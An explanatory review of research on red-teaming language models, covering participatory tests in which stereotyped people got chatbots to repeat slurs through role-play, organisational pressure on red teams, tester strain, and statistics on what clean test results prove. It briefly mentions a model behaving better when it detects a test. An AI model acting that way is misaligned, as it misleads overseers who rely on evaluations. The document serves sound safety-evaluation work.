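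People who have suffered a kind of abuse can supply details that others would have to invent. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans look down on. In 45 minutes each, the participants made a total of 82 attempts to get chatbots to repeat the stereotypes, and judged 52 successful. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university, then phones a friend and disparages the graduate. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it isn't clear how many of these scenes an outsider could have written. But Weidinger and colleagues found that annotators who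 belonged to the group under attack were more sensitive to the harm.

People who build sets of test prompts for others to use may have the narrowest experience. The 22 interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* all had a background in computer science, and 19 tested only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Kim's participants averaged nearly seven exchanges per attack, and the STAR conversations averaged about 16 turns. A tester who stops after one answer would probably miss flattery that builds over an evening, or a romance scam that leads to a request for money in the third week.

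None of these studies had security experts, doctors and the public test the same model with the same instructions, so they show what each group can notice but not which group would find the most problems.

### What employers allow

The right players can still miss a threat if their employer doesn't want them to find it. Most of the 17 people interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* did red-teaming work. Eleven said it started only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, finding a flaw in the basic design means expensive rework and a delay.

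One team testing weather-forecasting software got in through a back door and found that it could pause the sensors. Managers at first liked the team's invented disaster reports, which they thought might attract attention on social media, but then ordered the attacks to stop, and the team disabled the features its attacks relied on. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the blue team ought to win, much as the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 scripted Blue's victory. Anyone who read only the final results of such an exercise would think the defences had worked.

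Managers can narrow an exercise without meaning to protect anyone. On a government project, a risk specialist received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them, which is effectively a checklist method. Another manager told testers to use their imagination and skip published attacks, because the engineers would already have fixed those. If the manager was wrong, nobody tested the attacks that a criminal looking for an easy method would try first. One interviewee thought that red-teamers who know how a model was trained look for faults that follow from the training and become less creative.

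Junior staff may also find it hard to insist on an unwelcome finding. In one exercise, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. These accounts come from the testers, and their managers might remember things differently. The interviewees were also young, and more than half had done the work for less than a year.

### The strain of playing an abuser

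Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, point out that content moderators look at vile material other people made, whereas red-teamers have to think of such material themselves, ask the model for it, improve the request when the model refuses, and then write up the result. Some red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Many can't talk about the work because their employers require confidentiality.

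Knowing that the victim is software doesn't completely protect people from stress. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and still showed some when she communicated only by text. Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic, however, felt positive about their tasks.

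Kim and colleagues measured their participants' mood before and after the session. Distress rose sharply, by about one standard deviation, and afterward the participants thought that others valued their group less. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One of the five had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and participants felt they were protecting others. The researchers had screened out applicants with signs of trauma, so a less careful exercise might do more harm. The study also can't show how much of the strain came from attacking the chatbot and how much came from reading insults about oneself.

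Strain on testers can also change what they find. The practitioners who tried out personas for Deng and colleagues held back more when they wrote as "I", and they also invented different kinds of people. Ten of the eleven wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with hobbies such as cooking or hiking. Their third-person characters were more likely to have useful skills, like the spy who speaks three languages. One practitioner said that writing "I" felt too close and "I kept pulling back". A tester who pulls back may stop before the model fails and report that it is safe.

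Strain also affects who keeps doing the work. According to an interviewee in *Organization Matters*, men who disliked testing for pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers, who take on such tasks online, often do them alone, without preparation or support.

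Some precautions take little effort. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content, let them stop at any time with full pay, and gave them a break and a debriefing afterwards. Pendse and colleagues suggest learning from actors, who also play unpleasant people for work and have to leave the role behind afterwards.

### What a clean result proves

A red team can miss a fault even when its members hold nothing back and their boss doesn't interfere. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how likely this is. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, each test has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, has 520 prompts, and the chance that 520 independent tests all find nothing is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%.

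| True rate of harmful answers | 520 tests find nothing | 2,100 tests find nothing | 10,000 tests find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A clean result is therefore good evidence against common faults but poor evidence against rare ones. A team needs 299 tests to bring the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5% if the harm rate is one in a hundred, and 2,995 if it is one in a thousand. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

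Suppose someone starts out thinking that a rate of one harmful answer in a thousand and a rate of one in two thousand are equally likely. After 520 tests with no harmful answers, the probability she gives to the higher rate would fall only from 50% to about 44%. She could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 174. If real conversations resembled the tests, a rate just below that limit would mean more than 5,000 harmful answers in every million.

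All these figures depend on the tests being independent, but an expert's usually aren't, because she adjusts each attempt after reading the last answer. If her first idea about the model is wrong, a hundred attempts may all fail for the same reason and leave other weaknesses untested. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial needs a different person who starts without seeing the first one's notes. Even then, two people taught the same method may think alike, as the teams that used Persona non Grata tended to.

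Fixed lists have a milder form of the same problem, because they often include many versions of one prompt. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones.

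One campaign can still provide more evidence than a long list of fixed tests. In Kaur's illustration, an expert finds a serious fault in nine out of ten dangerous models but in only one out of ten acceptable ones. If she finds no serious fault, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, so a 50% probability becomes 90%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean tests to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in a thousand. But if she also reported serious faults in 85% of acceptable models, finding none would be only weak evidence that a model is acceptable.

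A company can check how well an expert finds a weakness by giving her some models known to have it and others that lack it, then counting how often she is right. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities but almost never report how often their testers detect them. An expert's failure to find a weakness would be even less reassuring if the model behaved better when it detected signs of a test.

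Public reports rarely give both the number of harmful cases and the number tested. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact figures for both. A clean result can also fail to hold for later versions of a model. For 81 of the 376 medical prompts that Chang and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 answered acceptably but at least one newer version didn't.

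### Test prompts and ordinary use

Even 10,000 clean tests may reveal little about what happens after release if users' questions differ from the test prompts. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test set, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real questions. On a measure of shared meaning, the scores were 0.19 and 0.055.

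The real questions came from ordinary use, and Kaur warns that the gap does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Good attack prompts should differ from ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or homework help. To learn how often a fault harms ordinary users, a company needs field tests in normal use as well as red teams, as *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

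Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and thinks building one matters more than lengthening existing test sets. Developers that ban malicious accounts already have some of this traffic. They could measure how closely their red teams' prompts resemble those from the banned accounts, and publish a similarity score without releasing any prompts.
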